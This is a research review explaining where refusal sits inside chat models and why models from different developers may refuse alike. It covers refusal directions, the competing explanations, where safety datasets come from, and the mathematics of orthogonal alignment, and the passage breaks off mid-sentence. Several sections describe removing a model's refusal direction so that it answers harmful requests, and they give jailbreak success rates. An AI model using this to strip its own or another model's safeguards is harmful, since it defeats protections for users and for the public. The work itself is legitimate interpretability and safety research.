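# Controlled experiments on why language models come to refuse in similar ways

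## Refusal inside a language model and what it means for models to converge

A chat model such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma answers most requests and refuses some, usually with a stock phrase like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Separate companies in the United States and China train these models, yet since 2024 researchers have kept finding that refusal depends on similar internal structures. Nobody has settled why. The developers may have trained on much the same text, trained on the outputs of one another's models, or copied the same conversation format. The architecture and the learning method may also tend to produce these structures whatever the data. To separate these explanations by experiment, researchers first need to know what refusal looks like inside a model and what would count as two models being alike.

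### From base model to chat model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers start with random weights (the network's adjustable numbers) and train the model on a very large body of general text, called the pretraining corpus. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant.

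Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, says this stage teaches instruction following, response format and use of the chat template, among other things. Preference training then makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. Not all models go through the same stages in the same order. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models stage by stage. OLMo 2 7B follows the order above, while Apertus 1.5 8B has reinforcement learning before preference training, and one branch of OLMo 3 7B has reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning. Safety data, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, is usually introduced during post-training, although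 base models already refuse some harmful requests.

The chat template is a set of fixed marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The markers after the user's request matter most here because the model processes them after it has read the whole request and before it writes any of its answer.

The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activation, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to these numbers in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token's list separately. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final list. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the list has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model. An activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a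 direction is an arrow in that space.

### The refusal direction and its two tests

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations:

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

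Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$ at layer $l$ and token position $i$, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the refusal direction at that layer and position. They computed a direction for every layer and every template token after the request, then kept the one that did best on held-out prompts.

The difference alone is weak evidence that the direction causes refusal, because harmful and harmless prompts also differ in vocabulary and topic, and the averages reflect those differences too. Researchers therefore run two causal tests. In the removal test, they subtract from every activation its component along the direction and count how many harmful requests the model still refuses. If refusals drop, refusal depended on the direction. In the addition test, they add the direction to the activations while the model processes harmless requests. If the model now refuses those requests,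 the direction is enough to produce refusal.

A single direction passed both tests in each of 13 chat models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction made them refuse fewer. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics in most of the models, so it had not simply broken them. However, scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell in every model. The families also differed in their post-training. Qwen and Yi learned to refuse through fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models through preference training.

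This result raises the question of convergence, but it is a bit weaker than it sounds. The procedure returns one direction per model because it looks for only one, and Arditi and colleagues did not compare the directions of different models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, note that studies of the refusal mechanism have generally located it in each model separately. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

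The paper's results also differ between model families. With its refusal direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a standard set of test requests without its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but to only 22.6% with it. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 74.8% without its default prompt and 79.2% with it. The explicit safety instructions in Llama's prompt don't seem to explain the gap on their own, because Qwen 7B still gave harmful answers to 75.5% of the requests when given the same prompt. Something in Llama 2 could still produce refusals after the direction was removed, and Qwen seems to have had no equivalent.

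### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging, optimising them to pass both tests without changing answers to harmless requests. They found cones of such directions. A cone is the set of all combinations $\sum_k \lambda_k \mathbf{b}_k$ of a few mutually perpendicular directions $\mathbf{b}_k$, where no weight $\lambda_k$ is negative and at least one is positive. Every tested model from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families had cones of up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone got worse as its dimension rose, and they got worse faster in small Qwen models than in large ones.

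Two refusal directions can be perpendicular without being separate mechanisms. When the group removed one of two perpendicular directions, this also weakened the expression of the other in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that are "representationally independent", meaning that removing either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several, each weaker than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew with each additional direction removed, and removing four or more together had a larger effect than removing the original averaged direction.

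However, the search took its target answers from models steered with the same averaged direction, so it optimised all the new directions towards one set of behaviours. Showing that a direction can control refusal also does not show that the model ordinarily uses it. The group did find partial evidence of such use, in the form of input text that suppressed one of the independent directions.

The newest test of the single-direction claim partly supports it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and using up to five added almost nothing. But different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. When the refusals came from an instruction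 to refuse everything, even five directions did not give reliable control. Two models are thin evidence about models in general, but if several directions in one model have the same effect, a mismatch between the directions found in two models may only mean that the method picked differently from similar sets.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the refusal direction from a direction for harmfulness. It compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template that follows, in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. To separate harmfulness from refusal, it examined harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. Activations for these requests mostly grouped by harmfulness at the last request token, and by whether the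 model refused at the last template token. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

They then built a task to separate the two causally. After a harmless request, they appended a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". So the difference between harmful and harmless prompts captures different things depending on where in the prompt one takes it. Removing the template tokens that follow the request also reduced refusal of harmful requests, from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

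Later work supports the separation but disagrees about where in the network it occurs. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studies a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. It locates harm detection in the middle layers and the writing of the refusal in late ones, along directions whose cosine similarity stays within 0.10 of zero at every layer. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are closely coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in late ones. The two papers define their directions slightly differently, so part of the disagreement could be due to measurement.

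Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven categories, including help with crimes, hate speech, professional advice, requests with missing information and requests for abilities a model lacks. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. Gemma's refusal rate rose to 92–100% on prompts that call for refusal and 93–100% on harmless ones. The style of refusal varied with the direction, from moral objection to plain confusion.

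Some of that similarity is a ceiling effect, since interventions that all push refusal to nearly 100% will look alike. There was also an exception in Qwen 7B, where adding the direction for incomplete requests left refusals at 50%, the same as with no intervention. Removing directions showed much clearer differences between the categories. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction stopped at most 14.1% of refusals on a common test pool, while removing one direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories stopped 81.1%. Joad and colleagues explain this with a shared core of internal features plus a tail of features specific to a topic or style. This seems a reasonable explanation of the removal results, though it rests on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

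### Four meanings of convergence

"Models converge on the same refusal mechanism" can mean at least four things, and the evidence differs for each.

Two models can converge in the sense that they have the same kind of structure, with a few directions in each being enough to switch refusal on and off. This sense of convergence is the best supported but the least informative, because researchers have found comparable directions for truth, sentiment, humour and much else. Refusal directions in every model may reflect only how these networks represent things in general.

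Models can have the refusal direction at a similar depth and token position. The original 13 models already differ in depth. The best direction came from layer 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B and from layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, two models of nearly the same size. Within the Llama 2 family, the relative depth ranged from about a quarter to about two thirds. Token position varied less, with nine of the 13 directions coming from the last template token. I would not rely heavily on the layer numbers, though, because each shows only the best of many candidates, and a neighbouring layer may have worked almost as well. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) makes a related distinction across a panel of models, between what refusal responds to and how the network commits to refusing, which can be at the layer where it reads the harm, early, or reversibly.

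Models can converge in behaviour by refusing the same prompts. The refusal profile, a model's refusal rate on each prompt in a fixed set, measures this. An overall refusal rate is not enough, because two models can each refuse 90% of harmful requests, yet the requests they fail to refuse can be entirely different.

Finally, two models can use the same refusal direction once their coordinates are aligned. The activations of separately trained models can't be compared directly, because the axes of each activation space are largely arbitrary and the spaces often differ in size. Researchers first have to fit a map between the spaces, such as a rotation (orthogonal alignment), and then test whether it takes one model's refusal direction to the other's. This is the most demanding of the four kinds of convergence, and the 13-model result provides no evidence about it.

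An explanation can account for convergence in one of these senses but not in another. A shared chat template could put refusal at the same token in two models that refuse different prompts. Distillation could give a student model its teacher's refusal profile even if the two models use different directions to produce it. An explanation can also account for only part of a single sense. Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining corpus strongly affected how often a model refused jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past refusal, but had very little effect on which ones it refused.

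## The competing explanations and what each predicts

To test an explanation of why models refuse in similar ways, researchers need to know what it predicts when they change one factor in training and hold the rest fixed. The natural baseline is a pair of models that differ only in their seed, the number that sets a training run's random choices. In their experiment with 25 pretraining corpora, Chang and colleagues found that a second run on the same corpus changes which jailbreak prompts a model refuses. A factor therefore counts only if changing it makes two models' refusals differ more than a new seed does.

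Each prediction is about the refusal profile or the refusal geometry. Refusal geometry covers how many directions mediate a model's refusals, at which layer and token they do so, and whether an orthogonal alignment maps them onto another model's directions.

### Shared data

"Shared data" covers two separate claims. The first is that developers pretrain on text from much the same web, so their base models learn much the same features, and post-training, which uses far less data, builds refusal from those features. If so, a different pretraining corpus should change both the geometry and the profile, even if post-training stays the same.

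*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gives this some support. It compares branches of one pretraining run that differ only in their last 500 million tokens, which are ordinary web text in one branch and safety-related text in another. After identical post-training, the branches refused differently. One pass through the 219-million-token safety corpus had most of the effect of repeating it to reach 500 million tokens. The corpus overlapped with 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, so pretraining text and safety data aren't fully separate.

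The second claim is that many developers use the same few safety datasets, so their models learn the same line between what to answer and what to refuse. If so, training on new harmful requests should change the profile, mostly in the topics where coverage changed. It should also change the geometry, because refusal would respond to different features of the request.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open post-training recipe, includes a test of how much safety data matters. When the developers left the safety datasets out of fine-tuning for the 8-billion-parameter model, its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, and most other scores barely moved. The model still scored fairly high without dedicated safety data, so some of its safe behavior may come from other sources, such as refusals in the ordinary chat data or in the pretraining text.

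### Distillation

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs or output probabilities. Each of the teacher's answers shows whether it refused that prompt, so with enough answers the student can learn which kinds of prompts the teacher refuses and apply the pattern to new ones. Many students have been trained on answers from a few teachers, mostly OpenAI's GPT models. Two students of the same teacher could therefore refuse in similar ways even if their developers never exchanged anything.

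The main prediction is that changing the teacher should move the student's refusal profile towards the new teacher's, including its mistakes. Shared odd mistakes are the best evidence, since a general concept of harm would not make two models refuse the same ordinary question.

Distillation predicts less about geometry, since a student can match its teacher's refusals using different internal directions. Teachers and students that start from the same base model may be an exception, as in subliminal learning, where a student picks up a teacher's trait from outputs with no visible connection to it.

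### Shared formats

The format explanation also contains two claims, one about chat templates and one about stock refusal openings.

The model computes the first token of its answer at the template's last token, so information about the request must reach that position to affect how the answer begins. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use there. It found between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models, compared with more than 33 at ordinary content tokens in three of them. So few dimensions would make a refusal mechanism with few directions more likely.

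However, one of the four models, GPT-OSS, has its own conversation format and shows the same narrowing, so any template may be enough to produce it. If so, a new template should move refusal to a different token, and perhaps a different depth, but leave the profile about the same. Testing this would be practical, since *Tulu 3* compared five templates on an early version of its data and average scores ranged only from 51.6 to 53.0.

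A more ambitious explanation is that post-training can produce most refusal behavior by making refusal openings more likely, because base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. When the researchers started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

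Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, derives from this why refusal might end up in so few directions. Let $h_i$ be the last-layer activation for harmful request $i$, at the position where the model predicts the first token of its answer. Let $r_i$ be the first token of the refusal in the training data. The gradient of the training loss with respect to that activation is

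$$\mathbf{g}_i = -\mathbf{w}_{r_i} + W\mathbf{p}_i$$

where $\mathbf{w}_{r_i}$ is the model's output vector for the token $r_i$, $W$ holds the output vectors of all tokens, and $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the model's current prediction. Training moves activations against the gradient, and so towards $\mathbf{w}_{r_i}$. If every refusal starts with the same token, requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm all push in one common direction.

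Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank of a matrix, which is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared largest singular value. It is 1 when all rows are parallel and grows as more directions carry the matrix's size. Take the matrix $E_r$ with one row per training example and a single 1 in the column of that example's first token. Its squared Frobenius norm is the number of examples, and its squared largest singular value is the count of the commonest first token. Hence

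$$\mathrm{sr}(E_r) = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. Four equally common first tokens give a stable rank of 4. If 90% of refusals share a first token, it is at most 1.11. "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I am unable" all start with "I", so a dataset can have quite varied phrasing and still have a stable rank of 1.

The formula describes the training targets, and inferring the model's internal geometry from it is less certain. The prediction term $W\mathbf{p}_i$ can mask the pattern, and so can the earlier layers. In an idealised case, each layer can change the stable rank by up to the square of its condition number (a measure of how unevenly it stretches different directions), and these factors multiply from layer to layer. The explanation still predicts that more varied first tokens will spread refusal over more directions and make removing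 any single direction less effective. The profile should hardly change, because the model still learns to refuse the same requests. Under this explanation, developers would not need to share any data for their models to converge, only the habit of starting refusals with "I".

### Inductive bias

Many sets of weights fit the same training data. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and a learning method to reach some of these solutions rather than others. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared way of representing the world, and gives three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger models are more likely to have the best solution among those they can reach. Deep networks favour simple fits to the data, and larger ones do so more strongly.

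An explanation of refusal based on inductive bias would start from the idea that answering or refusing is close to a yes-or-no choice across many topics. The simplest mechanism would be one shared signal that any harmful topic can raise and that controls the output. A separate mechanism for every topic could fit the same examples but would be more complicated. The few-direction structure should therefore survive a new corpus, new safety data and more varied openings, and change only with a new architecture or learning method. It should also become more uniform as models grow. Inductive bias predicts little about the profile, since a simple mechanism could set the boundary between answering and refusing almost anywhere.

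A test for a shared refusal mechanism needs a baseline from untrained models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models using centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity score that is high when two models place the same inputs in similar relative positions. Randomly initialised models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Architecture alone can evidently make activations look very similar, so a high score between two chat models is poor evidence that they share a learned refusal mechanism.

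### A common concept of harm

A rival to these four explanations is that models already have a concept of harm before post-training, which may only connect refusal to it. Every large body of human writing describes injury, theft and cruelty and sets them apart from ordinary life, so a model has to represent that difference to predict the text well. On this view the particular documents don't matter, and models from two developers that share no text, teacher or format would still refuse in similar ways.

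Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, show how this could work. They generated artificial languages that share abstract rules but differ in vocabulary and low-level grammar, then trained separate transformers on each. The models represented translated sentences similarly in their middle layers, although they had no sentence in common.

The theory also limits what the rival explanation can predict about geometry. Doshi and colleagues call two representations similar if the same inputs have the same neighbours in both, and aligned if the same information lies along the same directions, so that a readout trained on one works on the other. Even within one model trained on two languages, alignment appeared only when enough training sentences mixed the two. For separately trained models, a common concept of harm therefore predicts at most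 that a map fitted between their representations carries one model's refusal direction to the other's.

Similar representations may not even predict matching refusal directions. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that global similarity between models largely disappears after calibration, while agreement about near neighbours remains. A refusal direction is a global feature of the space because it is an average over a hundred or more unrelated prompts. Two models could therefore agree about which requests resemble each other and still have refusal directions that no rotation would align. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) raises another doubt. Topically related concepts clustered robustly in three of the four models it tested, but disguised true synonyms clustered robustly in only one. That looks more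 like shared word statistics than shared meaning, though the paper leaves the question open.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* provides the most direct evidence on refusal, from OLMo 3 7B. The model's representation of moral content was nearly complete by the end of pretraining, and post-training preserved it apart from one rotation of about 40 degrees. The refusal direction, however, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model. This is about twice the similarity for a matched random baseline, but still low enough to mean that post-training built most of the direction. Refusal also differs between model families, responding to a narrow signal of harm in OLMo 3 and to broader moral content in Llama 3.1 8B. Models could build refusal from a common concept, but that concept doesn't seem to determine the mechanism.

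Researchers could test whether models refuse in similar ways because of inductive bias or because they rely on a concept of harm they already have. They would teach models to refuse an arbitrary collection of unrelated topics. If inductive bias is the cause, refusal should again depend on a few shared directions. If the concept of harm is the cause, refusal of these topics should be spread across more directions.

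### The predictions side by side

The table shows what each explanation, taken as the only cause, predicts will change when researchers alter one factor in one of two otherwise matched models. "Both" means that geometry and profile change, and "none" means that the models stay as similar as two that differ only in seed. An asterisk marks a change that another explanation in the same row also predicts, at least in part.

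| What changes | Pretraining text | Safety data | Distillation | Chat template | Refusal openings | Inductive bias | Common concept of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining corpus of the same period | both | none | none | none | none | none | none |
| Pretraining text from before chat assistants | both* | none | profile* | none | none | none | none |
| Pretraining corpus without harm-related text | both* | none | none | none | none | none | both* |
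| New harmful requests, same author of the answers | none | both | none | none | none | none | none |
| Same requests, new author of the answers | none | profile* | profile* | none | geometry | none | none |
| New chat template | none | none | none | geometry | none | none | none |
| More varied first tokens in refusals | none | none | none | none | geometry | none | none |
| New architecture or learning method | none | none | none | none | none | geometry | none |

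Explanations that predict no change in the same experiment are also hard to tell apart. If refusal geometry stayed the same after pretraining on a new corpus, this would count against pretraining text as the cause, but it would be consistent with inductive bias, a common concept of harm, or unchanged safety data. Several causes may also operate together, in which case the size of each change matters more than whether a change occurs.

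### Who wrote the refusals in public safety data

The row where the requests stay the same but the author of the answers changes is the hardest to interpret. The answers are part of the safety data, so changing their author changes the data. If the old author was a language model, it also changes the teacher model. A developer who trains on a public dataset of GPT-written refusals is both sharing data with everyone else who uses it and distilling a GPT model. Six widely used datasets show how common this is.

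*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes the clearest case, the WildJailbreak dataset. GPT-4 wrote its 50,050 direct harmful requests, and GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals. The dataset reuses those refusals for 82,728 jailbreak versions of the requests, so GPT-3.5's judgement and phrasing shape the responses to more than 130,000 harmful prompts.

Several models wrote the answers in WildGuardMix. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, sent each synthetic request to eight models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 wrote another set of more complicated answers. Human annotators wrote some of the prompts, but those prompts have no answers. The *Tulu 3* developers later judged that the original answers came from weaker models and had GPT-4o write new ones. Two models described as trained on WildGuardMix may therefore have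 learned from answers written by different models.

There is less evidence about who wrote the refusals in CoCoNot, which covers requests that a model should decline for reasons beyond safety. *Tulu 3* gives only its general rule, which is to keep answers written by humans or frontier models and replace the rest with GPT-4o's. That rule doesn't show that humans wrote CoCoNot's refusals.

Training on BeaverTails or PKU-SafeRLHF distils an OpenAI model indirectly, because the models that wrote the answers had themselves been fine-tuned on its output. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had the model Alpaca 7B answer provocative questions that people had written, and crowdworkers only labelled and ranked the answers. For its successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) used Llama models fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. As *Suan* (2026) notes,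 those examples come from a self-instruct framework, in which a language model writes both the instructions and the answers. Alpaca's developers at Stanford used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for this.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is older. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers wrote the user's side of each conversation and chose between two answers, nearly all from Anthropic's proprietary 52-billion-parameter models. In a related paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), some models were prompted with 14 example dialogues to make them helpful, honest and harmless. The HH-RLHF paper appeared in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have been the teacher model.

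So none of the six is a documented source of human-written refusals. Some also contain fewer refusals than their names suggest. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to check pairs of answers and found that the preferred answer was unsafe in 82.2% of the pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 6.6% of those from HH-RLHF. The PKU-SafeRLHF labels mark the safer of two answers, both of which may be harmful.

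The choice of safety data affects what models learn. *WildTeaming at Scale* fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general data without refusals, and attacks succeeded on 59.1% of a standard set of harmful requests. The rate was 66.0% after adding older public safety data, including HH-RLHF, but only 3.1% after adding WildJailbreak, which contains GPT-written refusals.

Swapping one public dataset for another is a weaker manipulation than it appears, because both can descend from the same company's models. In a follow-up, Chang and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's safety data with a mixture that included PKU-SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. This changed the requests and the immediate authors, but PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails still descend from an OpenAI model.

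### Human refusals and older text as controls

Researchers can separate the effects of safety data and distillation by having people write the refusals, while keeping the same requests and the same decisions about which to refuse. If models trained on human-written refusals were as similar to one another as models trained on GPT-written ones, their similarity could not come from a shared teacher in the safety data. *Tulu 3* draws on two sources of human-written chat data: No Robots, with 9,500 prompts and answers by expert workers, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers created. Both are general chat collections, though, and a proper control would probably need people to write refusals for the purpose without consulting a chatbot.

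People probably also open their refusals in more varied ways than a chat model does. If so, switching from model-written to human-written refusals would change the geometry because the openings differ, whether or not distillation matters. To separate the effect of the openings from that of distillation, researchers would need a second copy of the human refusals with the first words replaced by a stock phrase.

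A base model trained on a recent web crawl may also have learned to refuse from another company's assistant before any post-training, because people have posted chatbot answers, including refusals, all over the web since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Filtering helps only a little. *Tulu 3* removed answers that mention models or their makers, but the remaining answers still reflect which requests the teacher model refused. Training only on text from before chat assistants is cruder but safer. Older text also covers different topics, so it is fairer to compare a model trained on an older corpus with one trained on the same corpus plus a known quantity of model-written refusals.

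## How to compare refusal geometry between two models

Many of these predictions concern geometry, so testing them requires a way to tell whether two models' refusal directions match. Cosine similarity between the directions works for two models built on the same base model, but for separately trained models it is close to zero whether or not they refuse by the same mechanism.

### Why separately trained models have unrelated coordinates

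A transformer has no preferred set of axes for its activations. Suppose someone replaces every activation $\mathbf{x}$ in a trained model with $Q\mathbf{x}$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix ($Q^\top Q = I$), which preserves all lengths and angles. To compensate, they change every matrix that reads activations from $W_{\text{in}}$ to $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$, and every matrix that writes them from $W_{\text{out}}$ to $QW_{\text{out}}$. A feed-forward step $F(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})$, with $\sigma$ a nonlinear function, then becomes

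$$F'(Q\mathbf{x}) = QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q\mathbf{x}) = Q\,F(\mathbf{x})$$

The rotation cancels before $\sigma$ and returns afterwards. Attention also reads and writes through matrices, so the same argument covers it. Between these steps, most recent models divide each activation by its overall size (RMSNorm), and rotation doesn't change that size. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves that the rotated network gives the same output as the original. *ARO* (2026) adds that all the matrices that touch the activations have to rotate together, across every layer. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that RMSNorm's learned scale factors must first be moved into the next matrix, and that LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, must be rewritten as RMSNorm.

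The refusal direction rotates with everything else, from $\mathbf{r}$ to $Q\mathbf{r}$. The cosine between $\mathbf{r}$ and $Q\mathbf{r}$ can take almost any value, depending on $Q$, even though the two models behave identically.

Training doesn't always end in the same coordinates, because random starting weights don't favour any particular rotation. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) fitted the best rotation $R$ between pairs of nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small model with 512-dimensional activations. The distance between a rotation in $d$ dimensions and no rotation is $\|R-I\|_F = \sqrt{2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}R}$. A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so its distance is about $\sqrt{2d}$, or 32 for $d = 512$. The fitted rotations matched that value to within 0.1%, so the copies were about as far apart as random rotations would put them.

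The cosine between two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.022 for $d = 2{,}048$. If one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages $1/d$. Chang and colleagues found a mean cosine of −0.021 between same-corpus models, with none larger than 0.046 in absolute value. One would expect such values from unrelated mechanisms, but also from a single mechanism in two sets of coordinates.

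### When the raw cosine works

Post-training starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them too little to rotate the whole activation space. Two models from the same pretraining run therefore keep nearly the same coordinates. In Chang and colleagues' models, the refusal directions of such pairs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.947.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use refusal directions to trace a model's ancestry. They averaged each model's refusal directions over its middle layers and compared seven models with their popular derivatives. The cosine similarity between a model and its derivatives was 0.97–0.99 after quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), 0.68–0.93 after fine-tuning and 0.67–0.79 after merging with other models. Between independently trained models, it averaged less than 0.01 in absolute value. In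 a larger test, the method assigned all 76 derivatives to the right family.

The fingerprint is good evidence of which pretraining run a model came from, but cosines near zero between families don't show that the families refuse in different ways, since a common mechanism in rotated coordinates would give the same result. High cosines also need careful interpretation. One of the Llama 3.1 8B derivatives had been distilled from a DeepSeek model, and its cosine with four of the others was 0.53–0.63. This doesn't show that distillation transfers a direction, because all five share the same starting weights.

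Even when two models share a base model, their refusal directions are comparable only if they come from the same layer, token position and kinds of prompt. Joad and colleagues recomputed one model's refusal direction from 100 random subsets of prompts, and the results had a mean cosine of 0.96 with a reference direction. When the reference came from just 32 prompts of each kind, the cosine fell to between 0.84 and 0.90. In the same model, a direction computed from a different pair of prompt groups had a cosine of about 0.10 with the main reference. Two studies that define "harmful" and "harmless" differently could therefore report a mismatch caused entirely by their choice of prompts.

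### Orthogonal alignment step by step

For separately trained models, researchers can first estimate the rotation between the two spaces. They run models A and B on the same prompts and subtract each model's average activation. They then place the results in the columns of two matrices, $X_A$ and $X_B$, so that matching columns come from the same prompt. The orthogonal alignment is

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \|RX_A - X_B\|_F$$

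A rotation doesn't change the norm of $X_A$, so minimising this error is the same as maximising $\mathrm{tr}(RX_AX_B^\top)$. With the singular value decomposition $X_BX_A^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$, that trace becomes $\sum_i \sigma_i\,(U^\top RV)_{ii}$. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when $U^\top RV = I$, which gives $R = UV^\top$.

A small example has two-dimensional activations and four prompts:

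| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Harmful 2 | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Harmless 1 | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| Harmless 2 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

The refusal directions are $\mathbf{r}_A = (4, 0)$ and $\mathbf{r}_B = (0, 4)$, with a cosine of 0. Multiplying the matrices and taking the decomposition gives

$$X_BX_A^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -4\\ 16 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

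The singular values are 16 and 4, and $R$ is a quarter turn. $R$ maps $\mathbf{r}_A$ to $(0, 4)$, which equals $\mathbf{r}_B$, so the cosine after alignment is 1.

A rotation preserves every angle, while a general linear map would fit the activations more closely but could stretch the space until unrelated directions line up. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared the two kinds of map on models trained separately on single languages. Looking up the nearest activation found the correct match 0.2% of the time with no map and 88.7% of the time with one rotation. More flexible maps had lower error but found fewer correct matches.

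Orthogonal alignment requires spaces of equal width, paired inputs and a linear relationship between the spaces (*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, 2026). In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) handle unequal widths with a map that acts as a rotation only up to the smaller of the two dimensions. Pairing by token requires a shared tokenizer, so comparisons between model families usually have to pair whole prompts.

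The fit is also sensitive to scale, because squared error gives the most weight to dimensions with large activations. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation to raw activations, the mapped direction had a cosine of 0.68 with the target's own direction for one source model and 0.35 for another. After they rescaled every dimension to the same variance, the cosine was 0.998 for both. But rescaling each dimension separately gives the combined map somewhat more freedom than a pure rotation.

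A more basic problem is that the harmful and harmless prompts used for the fit can produce the alignment by themselves. With $n$ prompts split equally between the two groups,

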